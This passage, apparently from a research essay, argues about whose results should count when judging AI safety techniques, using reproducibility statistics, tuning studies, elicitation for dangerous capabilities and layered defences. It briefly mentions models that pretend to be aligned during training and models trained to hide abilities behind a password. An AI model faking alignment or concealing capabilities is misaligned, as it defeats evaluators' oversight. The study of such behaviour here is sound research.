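| Engineer 2 | 70 | 82 | 12 |
| Engineer 3 | 60 | 81 | 21 |
| Average of all four | 76.25 | 83 | 6.75 |
| Average without the inventor | 70 | 82.3 | 12.3 |

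In a paper containing only the inventor's results, A would beat B by ten points. The other three engineers all do better with B, by 12.3 points on average.

The overall mean is 79.6. Method A averages 3.4 points below it and the inventor averages 10.4 above it, so without an interaction the inventor would score 79.6 − 3.4 + 10.4 = 86.6 with A. The inventor actually scored 95, so the interaction is 8.4 points. By the same calculation, Engineer 3 would score 67.1 with A but actually scored 60, an interaction of −7.1 points.

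A fair experiment would also invite B's inventor, and report both inventors' results separately from everyone else's.

Three ordinary engineers are too few to settle the matter, even though B scored higher for all three. B's leads of 4, 12 and 21 points vary so much that a 95% confidence interval for its average lead runs from about −9 to 33 points.

### Repeatability and reproducibility

Chemists and engineers have long had to check whether a measurement method gives the same answer in different laboratories. Standards Malaysia's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2002), the Malaysian edition of a 1994 international standard, defines two of their terms. Repeatability is how closely results agree when the same operator uses the same equipment on identical items within a short time. Reproducibility is how closely they agree when the laboratory, operator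 and equipment all change.

The standard covers one method at a time, so its model is simpler:

y = m + B + e

Here m is the general mean, B is the laboratory's bias and e is the error. The reproducibility standard deviation combines the spreads of B and e. Suppose that operators' average scores with an AI method have a standard deviation of 10 points, and that one operator's repeated runs have a standard deviation of 2. The reproducibility standard deviation is then √(10² + 2²) = 10.2. If the scores follow a normal curve, the difference between two runs will exceed about 5.5 points only once in 20 times when the same operator does both, and about 28 points equally rarely when different operators do them.

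Error bars from five runs with different random seeds show repeatability, or how much results vary when the same team reruns a method. An engineer who wants to know what results she will get needs to know its reproducibility, or how much results vary between teams, which nobody can calculate from one team's runs.

B includes the laboratory's equipment and surroundings as well as the operator's skill. For an AI method, these might include the computing budget, the scaffold and the company hosting the model. Researchers who want to isolate skill have to give everyone the same resources. The standard also assumes that the error has about the same spread in every laboratory. That may be reasonable for trained chemists following a detailed procedure, but a beginner's results may vary more between attempts than an expert's.

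### Why operators matter more than repeats

If *k* operators each run a method *n* times, the standard error of its average score is

√(between-operator variance/k + within-operator variance/(kn))

More runs per operator shrink only the right-hand term. With the standard deviations of 10 and 2 from above, four operators with ten runs each give a standard error of √(100/4 + 4/40) = 5.0 points.

| Operators | Runs each | Total runs | Standard error |
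|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 40 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 100 | 400 | 5.0 |
| 25 | 10 | 250 | 2.0 |
| 25 | 1 | 25 | 2.0 |

Going from ten runs to a hundred improves almost nothing, because it measures the same four people more exactly. Twenty-five people with a single run each do far better than four people with a hundred runs, at a sixteenth of the computing cost. (A second run each would still be worthwhile, to separate the interaction from the error.)

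The Standards Malaysia text gives similar advice. Experiments commonly use 8 to 15 laboratories, and when laboratories differ a lot, collecting more than two results from each adds little. But ten laboratories give only a rough estimate of the spread. With two results from each and standard deviations like those above, the estimated reproducibility standard deviation would be within about 45% of the true value 95% of the time. With 25 laboratories, it would be within about 28%. Measuring how much a method depends on its operator therefore takes more operators than roughly estimating its average score.

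Having the same people use both methods makes the comparison more precise, since someone who is good at everything raises both scores equally. Suppose the between-operator variance is 100, of which general skill accounts for 64 and the interaction between operator and method accounts for 36. If a different group of 25 people used each method, the standard error of the difference between the methods would be about √(2 × 100/25) = 2.8 points. If the same 25 people used both, it would be about √(2 × 36/25) = 1.7. Operators who use A first know the tasks better when they start on B, so half should start with B.

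### An experiment with 31 people

In *Black Magic in Deep Learning*, Anand, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested real operators, but on only one method. They asked 31 people to choose the hyperparameters for training an image classifier. Everyone had the same model, data, hardware and random seed, and up to 120 minutes. Eight had no experience of deep learning, 12 had less than nine months and 11 had more. Anand and colleagues then trained a model ten times with each person's final settings and measured its accuracy on new images.

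More experienced people needed fewer attempts and got better results, with a rank correlation of 0.60 between months of experience and accuracy. People's final settings averaged 55.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 26.3 points, while 320 random settings averaged 41.8%. Even among the experts, accuracy differed by as much as 5%.

Most of the experienced participants left the 11 optional hyperparameters at their default values at first, while the novices started changing them immediately. Everyone who began with the defaults ended above 50%. Perhaps one sentence advising novices to start with the defaults would have closed much of the gap, though people who do so unprompted may also be more careful in other ways.

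Someone who has never trained a neural network isn't an average practitioner of most AI safety techniques, so the correlation probably overstates how much skill matters among likely users. Anand and colleagues also hid the names of the dataset and the model, which stopped experts from using what they knew about either. Because everyone did the same job, the experiment can't show an interaction. Still, it took at most 62 hours of participants' time, and a small crossed experiment, with two methods and a model that trains quickly, would not have taken much more.

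### Tuning for each task or once for all

Researchers who can't recruit operators can instead measure how much a method relies on tuning. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (Adkins, Bowling and White, 2024) compares a method's average score with the best settings for each task to its highest average score with the same settings on every task. The difference is the method's hyperparameter sensitivity.

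Suppose a method has three settings and is tested on two tasks. The first setting scores 0.9 and 0.3 on the two tasks, the second 0.5 and 0.8, and the third 0.7 on both. Tuning for each task gives an average of (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85. The best single setting is the third, with an average of 0.70, so the sensitivity is 0.85 − 0.70 = 0.15.

Adkins and colleagues used this metric on PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and on six variants that rescale some of the numbers it works with, which some people had argued makes it easier to tune. They tested 625 settings on five simulated robots, in over 4.3 million training runs. Only three of the six variants improved the tuned score. All three were also more sensitive, and for two of them the sensitivity rose by more than the score. These three variants are better choices for someone who tunes carefully for each robot, but someone who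 doesn't might gain nothing from them.

They also count how many hyperparameters a user has to tune for each task to reach 95% of the best score. This matters because two methods can lose the same amount of performance without tuning, but one may need a single hyperparameter adjusted while the other needs a dozen.

The metric measures how much a method's best setting changes between tasks, which isn't the same as how much its results change between people. A method with one setting that is perfect for every task, and that fails at every other setting, would have zero sensitivity because nobody has to retune it for a new task. But an engineer who didn't know the right setting would almost certainly fail. The metric also depends on the tasks and the range of settings, and adding easy tasks on which any setting works would make a method look less sensitive.

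### Results at different tuning budgets

A tuning-budget curve shows the best result someone can expect after trying a given number of settings. If one setting in ten is good, a person who picks at random has a 41% chance of finding a good one in five trials and a 93% chance in 25. If only one in a hundred is good, 25 trials give a 22% chance. Two methods whose best settings are equally good can therefore give very different results to someone who tries only a few.

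*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) reports such curves for ten ways of learning to control robots or play Atari games from recorded examples, with about 200 settings tried for most combinations of method and dataset. On the robot tasks, most of the improvement came within the first 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the methods took longer to settle, so an engineer who wants one good model can stop earlier than a researcher who wants to know which method is better. On the Atari games, the ranking became fairly stable after 10 to 25 trials, while scores kept improving.

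Changing the settings produced more variation than changing the random seed in 92% of 731 combinations of method and dataset, or 83% after Omi and colleagues removed outlying settings. Among the best quarter of settings, the two kinds of variation were about equal. Researchers who run one untuned setting with many seeds therefore usually miss the larger source of variation.

Good default settings can replace part of the search. Omi and colleagues took the best 10% of settings from some tasks, used the median of each hyperparameter as a new default, and tested these defaults on tasks they had left out. On a scale where 1 roughly matches the policy that produced the recorded examples, the score rose from 0.47 with a software library's existing defaults to 0.70 with the new ones. Full tuning, which took about 200 trials, reached 0.93, so the new defaults gave an engineer half the benefit of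 tuning without any search.

These curves show the results an unusually well-informed user would get, because Omi and colleagues chose sensible ranges to search and scored every model on the task it had to do. A real operator may search the wrong range or choose a bad model by relying on a misleading metric, such as validation loss in DPO.

### One setting for nine tasks

AlgoPerf, a public benchmark for optimisers (the rules that update a model's weights during training), has a track that forbids tuning for individual tasks. Entrants submit one set of hyperparameters for nine tasks, including translation, speech recognition and turning MRI scanner data into images. They may choose a batch size for each task, and their software may adjust other settings during training, but the time this takes counts against them. Each entry must reach a target on each task within a time limit. *Towards Easier-to-Tune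 Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 13 entries in the 2026 results reached only six of the nine targets.

Kasimbeg and colleagues also tried 100 random settings of four optimisers on all nine tasks. The scores in the table are the time limit divided by the time taken to reach the target, averaged over the tasks, so higher is better. If a run hadn't reached the target, they estimated when it would, and scored it zero if it would take more than twice the limit.

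| Optimiser | Best setting for each task | Best single setting | Share of score kept | Median random setting | Settings that scored 0.2 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 1.97 | 0.93 | 47.0% | 0.06 | 71% |
| NAdamW | 1.51 | 0.99 | 65.5% | 0.00 | 70% |
| AdEMAMix | 1.40 | 0.58 | 41.5% | 0.00 | 85% |
| DiLoCo | 1.28 | 0.79 | 61.4% | 0.43 | 1% |

These optimizers show a method-operator interaction, although the operators are hypothetical. Muon is best for an expert who tunes for each task, while NAdamW is slightly better for someone who copies one well-chosen setting. DiLoCo is worst for the expert but by far the best for someone who picks a setting at random, and it stays ahead for people who can try up to about five settings.

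The figures overstate how well copying a single setting works, because Kasimbeg and colleagues chose the setting after seeing its results on all nine tasks. It might do worse on a tenth. The failure rates also depend on the ranges they searched, and a narrower range for Muon might have excluded many of its failures.

The leaderboard entries show how much a method's score depends on who sets it up. Two versions of Muon scored 0.28 and 0.42, where 1 would mean being the fastest on every task. About 0.11 of the difference came from their hyperparameters and the rest from the software. An AdEMAMix entry took second place with a warm-up of 500,000 steps, even though the tasks last at most about 113,000. Its distinctive feature therefore had little effect, and the entry was essentially a well-tuned AdamW, an older optimiser. The AdEMAMix entry that did use the feature came 12th. Someone who saw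 only the leaderboard could have wrongly credited the new feature for the second-place result.

### Hierarchical models

Real data on operators will often be patchy, with ten runs from one person and two from another. Hierarchical models can handle this. They estimate each operator's effect and the spread of all the operators' effects together, and pull each estimate towards the average according to how little data supports it. In the simplest case, the model multiplies an operator's observed distance from the average by

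between-operator variance/(between-operator variance + within-operator variance/n)

If the standard deviation is 5 between operators and 10 within an operator's runs, and an operator has four runs, the shrinkage factor is 25/(25 + 100/4) = 0.5. An operator who scored 20 points below average would be estimated at 10 points below, since half of the shortfall was probably bad luck.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) describes a software package from the UK AI Security Institute that fits such models to AI evaluations. In one example, a Claude model gets 47% of 1,257 coding questions right and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. Pooling all the answers gives about 78%, because most of the questions are reasoning questions. The package's overall estimate is about 66%, midway between the scores for the two domains. The same approach could keep one very active engineer from dominating a method's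 average.

The HiBayES examples have no operator term, but an analyst could add one, along with an interaction between operator and method. The study design also has to allow the effects to be separated. UK AISI reports that in the 2025 joint exercise on hacking, which used HiBayES in part of its analysis, each institute varied different settings. If only one team tried a setting, no model can fully separate the team's effect from the setting's. To separate them, every institute would have had to run every setting.

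HiBayES also requires starting assumptions, called priors, about the likely size of each spread. With only a few operators, these can strongly affect the result. The priors in Luettgau and colleagues' examples give only about a 5% chance that the standard deviation between domains exceeds 0.2 on the log-odds scale. For scores near 50%, 0.2 is about five percentage points. An analyst who copied these priors for an operator term would start by assuming that operators hardly differ.

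Caution is also needed with a suggested rule that two models perform equally well if the narrower of their intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. An interval can be wide simply because there is little data. If four engineers tried one method and forty tried another, someone using the rule could conclude that the methods were equal when the four engineers' results were too varied to show anything. It would be safer to decide beforehand what difference would be too small to matter, then check whether the whole interval for the difference falls within that limit.

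Statistical software also has operators. Luettgau and colleagues rate the quality of a HiBayES analysis as highly difficult to check, though they give ordinary *t*-tests the same rating. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents another toolkit, acknowledges that its developers ran no user study and asks whether people would still ignore uncertainty when making decisions.

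### AI agents as stand-in operators

AI agents could make a crossed experiment much cheaper. They can follow the same instructions hundreds of times, starting afresh each time, so no agent brings what it learned about the tasks under one method to the next. Where agents will apply the technique in practice, as in many automated audits, they are the right operators to test.

But repeated runs of one agent still count as one operator. AuditBench ran the same investigator 16 times on each model with each tool, so *k* = 1 and *n* = 16 in the formula above. More runs would measure that agent's performance more precisely, but they wouldn't show how much other agents differ from it.

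Using several different models helps only if they make different mistakes. If the results of 25 agents have a standard deviation of 10 and a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the standard error of their average is

√(100 × (1 + 24 × 0.5)/25) = 7.2 points

Two unrelated operators would give 7.1. Models trained on much the same text may well share habits, such as relying on the same outdated tutorial.

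It is also unclear how well agents represent people. In the joint exercise, which provides the nearest evidence, judge models disagreed with human annotators about a quarter of the time. Judging a finished transcript is probably easier to imitate than running a whole method. Researchers could check by having people and agents use the same few methods. If the methods ranked in the same order by results, with similar gaps between them, and the agents made the same kinds of mistakes as the people, agents could reasonably stand in for people on similar methods.

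### Finding average practitioners

The Standards Malaysia text recommends choosing laboratories at random from all those that use the method, and warns that volunteers may not be typical. It also advises against using only laboratories that helped develop the method, or only specialist ones chosen to show what the method can do "in expert hands".

Selecting practitioners at random requires a list of them. A company that sells fine-tuning could use its customer accounts and pay a random sample of customers to take part. Outside researchers might have to invite people who have shared fine-tuned models on a site such as Hugging Face, which would miss everyone who keeps their models private. Either group should record who declines, because busy people with little interest in safety may be the most likely both to refuse and to make mistakes.

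Evaluators also have to decide whether to average over engineers or over models. If one company's specialists fine-tune half of all the models in use, the typical model is fine-tuned by someone more skilled than the typical engineer. Counting each engineer once is useful for writing documentation, but an estimate of how safe the models in circulation are should give the specialists half the weight.

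Researchers should also record each person's experience, as Corrigan and colleagues suggest for surgeons, so that they can recalculate the average if the mix of users changes. The standard likewise calls for a new experiment if the laboratories stop being representative. For AI techniques, the mix of users could change within months, as new people and agents take up the work.

### How much help to give them

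An experiment with operators tests a method together with its instructions. The standard requires a fully detailed written procedure for the measurement. If laboratories still get very different results, the procedure may not be detailed enough. Large differences between engineers' results can likewise be a reason to rewrite the documentation and repeat the experiment with engineers who haven't seen the old version.

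Participants should get the help that users will have once the method is public. That might include the paper, the code and a forum for questions, but not direct access to the inventor. Engineers who normally work with an AI assistant should have it in the experiment too. Otherwise the experiment could make a method look harder to use than it is.

Researchers could also test whether training is worthwhile by giving it to a randomly chosen half of the participants. Suppose, in the invented example, a day's training raised the ordinary engineers' average with A from 70 to 85 and left their average with B at about 82. A company would then choose A if it could train its staff and B otherwise. Testing people again on their fifth attempt would show how much they learn by practice alone.

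### Counting the people who give up

Some participants will not finish, and leaving them out can reverse the result. Suppose ten engineers try to make a model safer with each of two methods. With the harder method, six finish with an average safety score of 90 and four give up. With the easier one, all ten finish with an average of 80. Among those who finish, the harder method's average is ten points higher. But if the engineers who give up release the original model, which scores 50, the harder method's average across all ten is (6 × 90 + 4 × 50)/10 = 74, six points lower than the easier method's.

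When a participant gives up on a method, the score should reflect what would happen next in practice. An auditor who abandons a tool has found nothing with it, though she may still find something by other means. An engineer who can't get a safety method to work might release the original model, hire a specialist or cancel the product. Researchers could ask participants what they would do, and should report the share who gave up alongside any average score.

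Adkins and colleagues left out settings that made training break down in more than 10% of runs, and ignored any broken runs in the settings they kept. This may be reasonable for comparing well-chosen settings, but inexperienced users get broken runs too. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) note that scientists studying how rats learn mazes often exclude the worst performers, because they know of genes that cause poor performance on particular tasks. Reinforcement learning researchers have no such knowledge, so Patterson and colleagues advise caution about dropping outliers.

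AlgoPerf does the opposite and gives an entry no credit on a task if it misses the target, even narrowly. When Kasimbeg and colleagues made the targets 12% easier, one version of Muon rose from sixth place to first. For a safety method, a near miss might be almost as good as success if the target is arbitrary, but it might be useless if the target marks the limit of acceptable risk.

Under the measurement standard, analysts remove outlying results before they calculate reproducibility. In chemistry, an outlier may only mean that an instrument was broken. But if one engineer's model ends up far less safe than the others, its users may be the ones who come to harm, so an experiment on safety methods should keep that result and report the worst outcomes as well as the average. Finding such outcomes takes many operators. If one engineer in 20 gets a disastrous result, an experiment with four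 engineers has a 19% chance of including at least one such engineer, compared with 72% for an experiment with 25.

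## Whose results should count: the arguments

The case for judging safety techniques by average practitioners' results rests on three premises.

1. A safety technique protects people only as somebody applies it.
2. Most of the people who apply it won't be its inventors.
3. The inventors' results don't reliably predict what those people will get.

The conclusion is that people should judge a technique by its results in average practitioners' hands. Each of the three premises is true of some techniques and doubtful for others. Even if all three are true, they only support judging a technique by the results that its eventual users will get, and those users may be far from average.

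### Protection depends on how someone applies the technique

A good method makes people safer only if someone uses it. Narayanan and Kapoor go further in *AI safety is not a model property*. They argue that safety depends largely on the setting in which people use a model, so with a few exceptions nobody can establish it by examining the model alone. If they are right, an organisation that deploys even a perfectly trained model must still do much of the work of making it safe.

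A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, agrees that many safeguards belong in the surrounding system but argues that others belong in the model. When a developer trains a model to refuse to help with nerve gas, a few specialists apply the technique once, and thousands of companies benefit without applying anything. The first premise still holds in this case, but the hands that matter are the specialists'. (The companies' own hands matter again if they fine-tune the model and weaken its refusals.)

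The premise also concerns only protection, and research can be worth doing for other reasons. An auditing tool that only its inventor can operate might reveal how models hide their motives, and someone else could apply that knowledge to build a tool that is easier to use. A funder can reasonably credit the inventor for this, but a bank choosing a tool for its own staff has no reason to.

### Who the practitioners are

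The second premise is weakest for the most advanced models. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for companies that make them includes a *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025), which assumes that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the legal duties it covers. If a method is useful only to those companies, its practitioners are perhaps a dozen specialist teams, and its inventors may work on one of them.

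Many more organisations adapt, deploy and test models that others have built. In *Don't just aim for Frontier Labs* (2026), Emile Delcourt, who works in cybersecurity, argues that every organisation that adopts AI needs its own people with safety skills. Delcourt uses the term "factory-gate fallacy" for the view that safety work is finished where the product is made. Other industries rejected this view long ago. Under American guidance from 2011, each bank is responsible for the risk that its mathematical models are wrong, even if a vendor built them. Airlines need their own safety staff however well Boeing builds the aircraft. The EU's AI Act likewise requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep logs and have competent people oversee the systems.

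Delcourt accepts that some safety work belongs with developers. Studying a model's internal workings takes access that outsiders rarely have, and a developer is usually best placed to see attacks across all its customers. But Delcourt thinks most safety work has to happen close to where people use the system, and many organisations seem unprepared for it. Delcourt reports that 70% of banking firms already use AI agents to some extent, but fewer than 12% think their plans for governing AI are clear and properly funded. In a survey of more than 670 professionals, about half of those working on AI governance were in legal, privacy, ethics or compliance roles. The average practitioner of some techniques may therefore be a compliance officer who has never trained a model.

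These comparisons support the second premise better than the conclusion. Airlines need skilled pilots, but the industry trains and licenses them rather than judging an aircraft by how well an average person flies it. A regulator who agreed with everything in Delcourt's essay could require qualified staff without making the techniques any easier.

The typical operator may also soon be an AI agent. Claude now writes about 90% of Anthropic's code, according to the company's October filing for its stock market listing (Ducellier 2026, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude*). Before February 2025, Claude's share of the production code was in the low single digits (The Decoder, *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*). Anthropic also estimates that Claude leads 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its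 AI R&D work*). Anthropic builds coding agents, so other companies are probably heading towards these figures but have not reached them yet.

A person can leave the coding to an agent and still make many of the decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions in which people worked with its coding agent between October 2025 and April 2026. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and the agent made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. If preference training follows the same pattern, the agent will write the training script and perhaps choose the learning rate, while the person decides what counts as finished, including which safety tests the model has to pass. The operator to study would then be a person and an agent working together.

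### Whether inventors' results predict other people's

The third premise is often true, but later operators' lack of skill isn't always the reason. Selective publication probably caused most of the gap between the results of academic and government nudges. In the experiment by Carbone and colleagues, people with limited training forecast about as well as experts.

Inflated results can still rank techniques correctly, as long as the techniques' relative performance doesn't depend strongly on who uses them. Few studies of AI safety techniques have tested whether it does with real operators.

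Results can also fail to carry over when the operator makes no mistakes. Vishwarupe and colleagues tested three leading models with four scaffolds, ranging from a plain chatbot to a prompt that told the model to help users check its answers. That prompt raised one model's score on this behavior to the maximum and had no measurable effect on another's. An engineer who copied the prompt word for word might get the full benefit or none, depending on the model.

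Having typical users test a method instead of its inventors removes only one source of error. If fifty ordinary engineers test the method on one model, their average result may still be a poor guide to how well it will work on next year's model.

### Best, average, weakest or actual hands

Even if inventors' results are a poor guide, we still have to decide whose results to use instead. Suppose 100 companies can each protect a chatbot with one of two methods. With method A, every company's chatbot refuses 96% of harmful requests. With method B, 99 companies' chatbots refuse 99% of them, but one company makes a mistake and its chatbot refuses none.

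| Whose results count | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Best hands | 96% | 99% |
| Average over all companies | 96% | 98% |
| Weakest hands | 96% | 0% |
| Actual users | 96% | Depends on where the harmful requests go |

B does better than A at the typical company and on average across all companies. But if the careless company receives a share *s* of all harmful requests, B refuses 99 × (1 − *s*) per cent of the total, which is worse than A once *s* is above about 3%. If requests are spread evenly, *s* is 1% and B is better. If the careless company is large and receives a tenth of them, B refuses only 89%. If criminals try one chatbot after another until one helps, nearly all the serious requests end up at the careless company, and B refuses almost none of them.

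One careless user can matter more than the average result, especially when attackers can choose whom to attack or when a single failure would do enormous harm. The average is a better measure for ordinary accidents that do about the same harm wherever they happen. For example, if a customer-service chatbot sometimes quotes the wrong refund policy, it is reasonable to care about the total number of customers it misleads.

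Taken literally, the weakest-hands standard is useless because someone will always forget to switch the protection on, so every method scores zero. A more practical version would use the results of the worst 1% or 5% of users. The organisation behind a technique can also change who the weakest user is by offering the technique only to qualified teams, or by running its own check on each finished model before release.

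The actual-user standard seems the most defensible of the four because it weights each operator's results by the harm that depends on them. It matches the best-hands standard if only experts will use the technique, and comes close to the weakest-hands standard if attackers will look for the weakest user. Its disadvantage is that someone has to find out who the users are. A company could be tempted to assume they are very competent, so it should describe the expected users before it sees the results.

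### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Average practitioners' results are a particularly bad standard for testing whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help make a biological weapon. Evaluators try to find the most the model can do, and after release some users may try the same with worse intentions. If the evaluators are less skilled than those users, they may miss a dangerous ability and wrongly conclude that the model is safe.

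Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous capability. A skilled evaluator detects it 90% of the time and a weak one 40% of the time, and neither ever raises a false alarm. When the skilled evaluator finds nothing, the chance that the model is dangerous falls from 10% to about 1%, but when the weak one finds nothing, it falls only to about 6%. If the weak evaluator does find the capability, the finding is as reliable as the skilled evaluator's. In this kind of testing, lack of skill causes false reassurance much more often than false alarms.

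Users also outnumber evaluators. METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models, points out that the users of a widely deployed model may try many ways of drawing out its capabilities. If each attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, a million independent attempts will produce about ten successes. An evaluator who makes 1,000 attempts of the same quality has about a 1% chance of even one success, so she has to make much better attempts than the typical user.

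This has happened with real models. *The Elicitation Game*, which tests elicitation methods on models trained to hide abilities behind a password, notes that people have discovered unsuspected capabilities, sometimes long after release. An evaluator's budget matters as well as their skill. The UK's AI Security Institute found that giving agents more computing time raised their success rates by up to 25%, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents...*. But in the international hacking exercise, doubling one model's token limit hardly helped, so an evaluator can't assume that a bigger budget is enough.

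The EU's code comes close to the actual-user standard. Under the code, companies should use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, and should match both the elicitation abilities of people who might misuse the model and the tools and scaffolds the model will have in ordinary use. The code also gives a doctorate or three years' experience in a relevant field as examples of suitable qualifications for evaluators, and at least 20 working days as an appropriate amount of time for most risks.

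A company that follows this standard still has to say how capable it thinks the misusers are. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework that ties elicitation effort to the resources of likely misusers. The paper gives the framework 75% on this point and calls for more detail about those resources. The EU's code is more specific in its security rules, which describe non-state attackers as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. A similar description of a would-be bioweapon maker would let outsiders judge whether evaluators had tried hard enough.

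Not every evaluation needs an expert, though product teams shouldn't be the ones to decide whether a new model can help with a bioweapon. If thousands of these teams are going to check their own chatbots, an evaluation meant for them should work when they run it. Many of them currently rely on trying a few prompts to see whether the answers feel right.

### Can training or automation supply the skill?

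If average practitioners get poor results, one might train them instead of rejecting the technique. This is most promising for techniques with few users. Training a dozen teams at the leading companies costs little compared with building their models, and the teams will use what they learn repeatedly. Training is much less realistic for tens of thousands of engineers who fine-tune a model once and then move on. A safer default setting would probably do more good for them than a course.

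Software can supply some of the skill, as it did for Box-Jenkins, and coding agents could in principle do so for almost any technique. Anthropic's study of its coding agent is the largest test of how much the user's expertise still matters. Claude read each transcript, rated the user's expertise at the task, and judged whether the session succeeded. A "verified" success needed hard evidence, such as code that passed its tests. After adjustment for the type and value of the work, 15% of novices' sessions were verified successes, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or better. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

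Expertise therefore still mattered, but the agent had changed which kind. Among sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%. The expertise that helped was an understanding of the problem, so an accountant who knew exactly which rules a script had to enforce counted as an expert even if she had never programmed. In AI safety, an agent might competently fine-tune a loan-assessment model for someone who doesn't know that the model needs a fair-lending test.

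Moving from novice to intermediate brought most of the improvement, and deep expertise added little more. Armstrong drew a similar conclusion from the forecasting experiment. If safety techniques work the same way, a little training could give practitioners most of the benefit, which would make the objection from training fairly strong.

These figures warrant caution. Because Claude judged expertise and success from the same transcript, a session that went well may have made the user look more expert. Anthropic also sells the agent, though it had no obvious reason to exaggerate how badly novices do with it. Newer models may have narrowed the gap since April. And an agent writing ordinary software can often detect its failures by running tests, whereas a model with damaged safety training may pass every test the user thought to request.

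The objection that automation will supply the skill may well be right. It is a prediction about how the technique will perform once automated, so the sensible way to test it is to give practitioners the automated version and measure their results.

### Techniques that are still young

New techniques usually come with poor instructions and no software, so judging them by average practitioners' results could lead researchers to abandon them early, as would have happened to text completion in AuditBench. If a field dropped every technique that did badly when ordinary users first tried it, it would keep only the methods that were easy to use from the start.

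This is a good reason not to use the standard when deciding what to research. At that stage, the inventors' own results are informative, because a technique that fails even for them probably isn't worth simplifying. But the argument doesn't justify relying on the technique before anyone has simplified it. Similarly, a hospital can support trials of a new operation without letting every surgeon perform it.

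A technique's supporters can also keep using its immaturity to excuse poor results. Defenders of Box-Jenkins blamed the analyst for years, and supporters can always promise better documentation. It would help if they said in advance what they would fix and how much they expected practitioners' results to improve. If the new version met that target with new users, it would show that the technique had only been immature. If two or three versions missed it, funders would have a reason to lose patience.

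A more serious difficulty is that a careful trial with dozens of practitioners might take a year, and by then the models and the agents helping the engineers may both have changed. For a technique that will be obsolete within months, a small test with ten ordinary engineers may be the most anyone can do, but it would still be better than having only the inventors' results.

### Easy methods and hard problems

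A standard based on average practitioners might also favour methods that are easy to use but too weak for the most dangerous problems. Dung and Mai (2025) provide some support for this worry in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, which compares seven alignment techniques against seven "failure modes", conditions in which a technique might fail to keep a system safe. They consider three of the techniques easy to implement: reinforcement learning from human feedback, the same method with AI feedback, and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model. All three were vulnerable to the same five failure modes, including one in which a model starts pretending to be aligned early in its training.

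By contrast, Dung and Mai thought Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict things without pursuing goals, would avoid four of those five. But it would probably be much less capable than ordinary models, so companies would have a strong incentive not to build it. They call this kind of drawback a "safety tax". Their ratings come from theoretical analysis, which they describe as highly exploratory.

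A method with a low safety tax isn't necessarily easy for an average practitioner to use. DPO takes little compute to run, but people can still get bad results by choosing the wrong settings. Conversely, a company might accept a high safety tax by using a very limited model that nobody could misconfigure. Low-cost methods also don't all have the same weaknesses. Representation engineering changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity. Dung and Mai describe it as low-cost and find it vulnerable to only two of the seven failure modes.

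The objection also mistakes ease of use for the standard, which is results. An easy method that can't stop a deceptive model gets bad results no matter who uses it, and a test that includes deceptive models should reveal this. But practitioners may mostly test methods on cases they can score, such as refusals of obviously harmful requests, and this would make the easy method look excellent. Experts therefore need to design the test, even if the participants aren't experts.

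Every method may also prove too weak in the hands of the people who would use it, in which case choosing the best one would be a mistake. If a method that only experts can use is strong enough, only experts should handle the systems that need it. If even the expert methods are too weak, the organisation should not deploy the system for that purpose.

### When one team applies every layer

Companies rarely rely on just one technique. They might combine safety training, a filter on the model's answers and a monitor for misuse, hoping that one will work when another fails. If one does, average practitioners may not need to apply any single technique very well.

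Layering safety techniques works only if they tend to fail in different circumstances. Dung and Mai give the example of ten techniques that each have a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion, but if the techniques always fail in the same circumstances, it is still 10%, the same as for one technique.

Dung and Mai discuss conditions that defeat several techniques, such as a deceptive model, but not the people who apply the techniques. It seems reasonable to infer that having one team apply them all can have the same effect. A team that doesn't understand safety training may also set the filter's threshold badly and leave the monitor's alerts unread.

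Suppose that nine teams in ten are skilled, and each of their three layers fails 5% of the time. For the remaining, unskilled team, each layer fails 50% of the time. Averaged over all the teams, a layer fails 9.5% of the time. Someone who knew only this average and assumed independence would expect all three to fail together about once in 1,170 cases (0.095³). But each team applies all of its own layers, so the true rate is

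0.9 × 0.05³ + 0.1 × 0.5³ = 1.26%

or about once in 79 cases. This is about 15 times as often, and the unskilled tenth of teams accounts for 99% of these failures. The calculation even assumes that the layers fail independently within each team, which may be too optimistic.

Testing each technique separately with average practitioners would miss this problem, because it would measure each layer's average failure rate correctly but not how often the layers fail together. To measure that, researchers would have to give the same teams all three layers and record the joint failures.

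Having a different team apply each layer would help. In the example, if chance alone decided which team applied each layer, the rate of joint failure would fall back to about one in 1,170. A company could get some of this benefit by leaving the safety training to the model's developer, buying the filter from another supplier and running only the monitor itself. But if all three organisations hand the work to the same AI agent, every layer may contain the same mistake.
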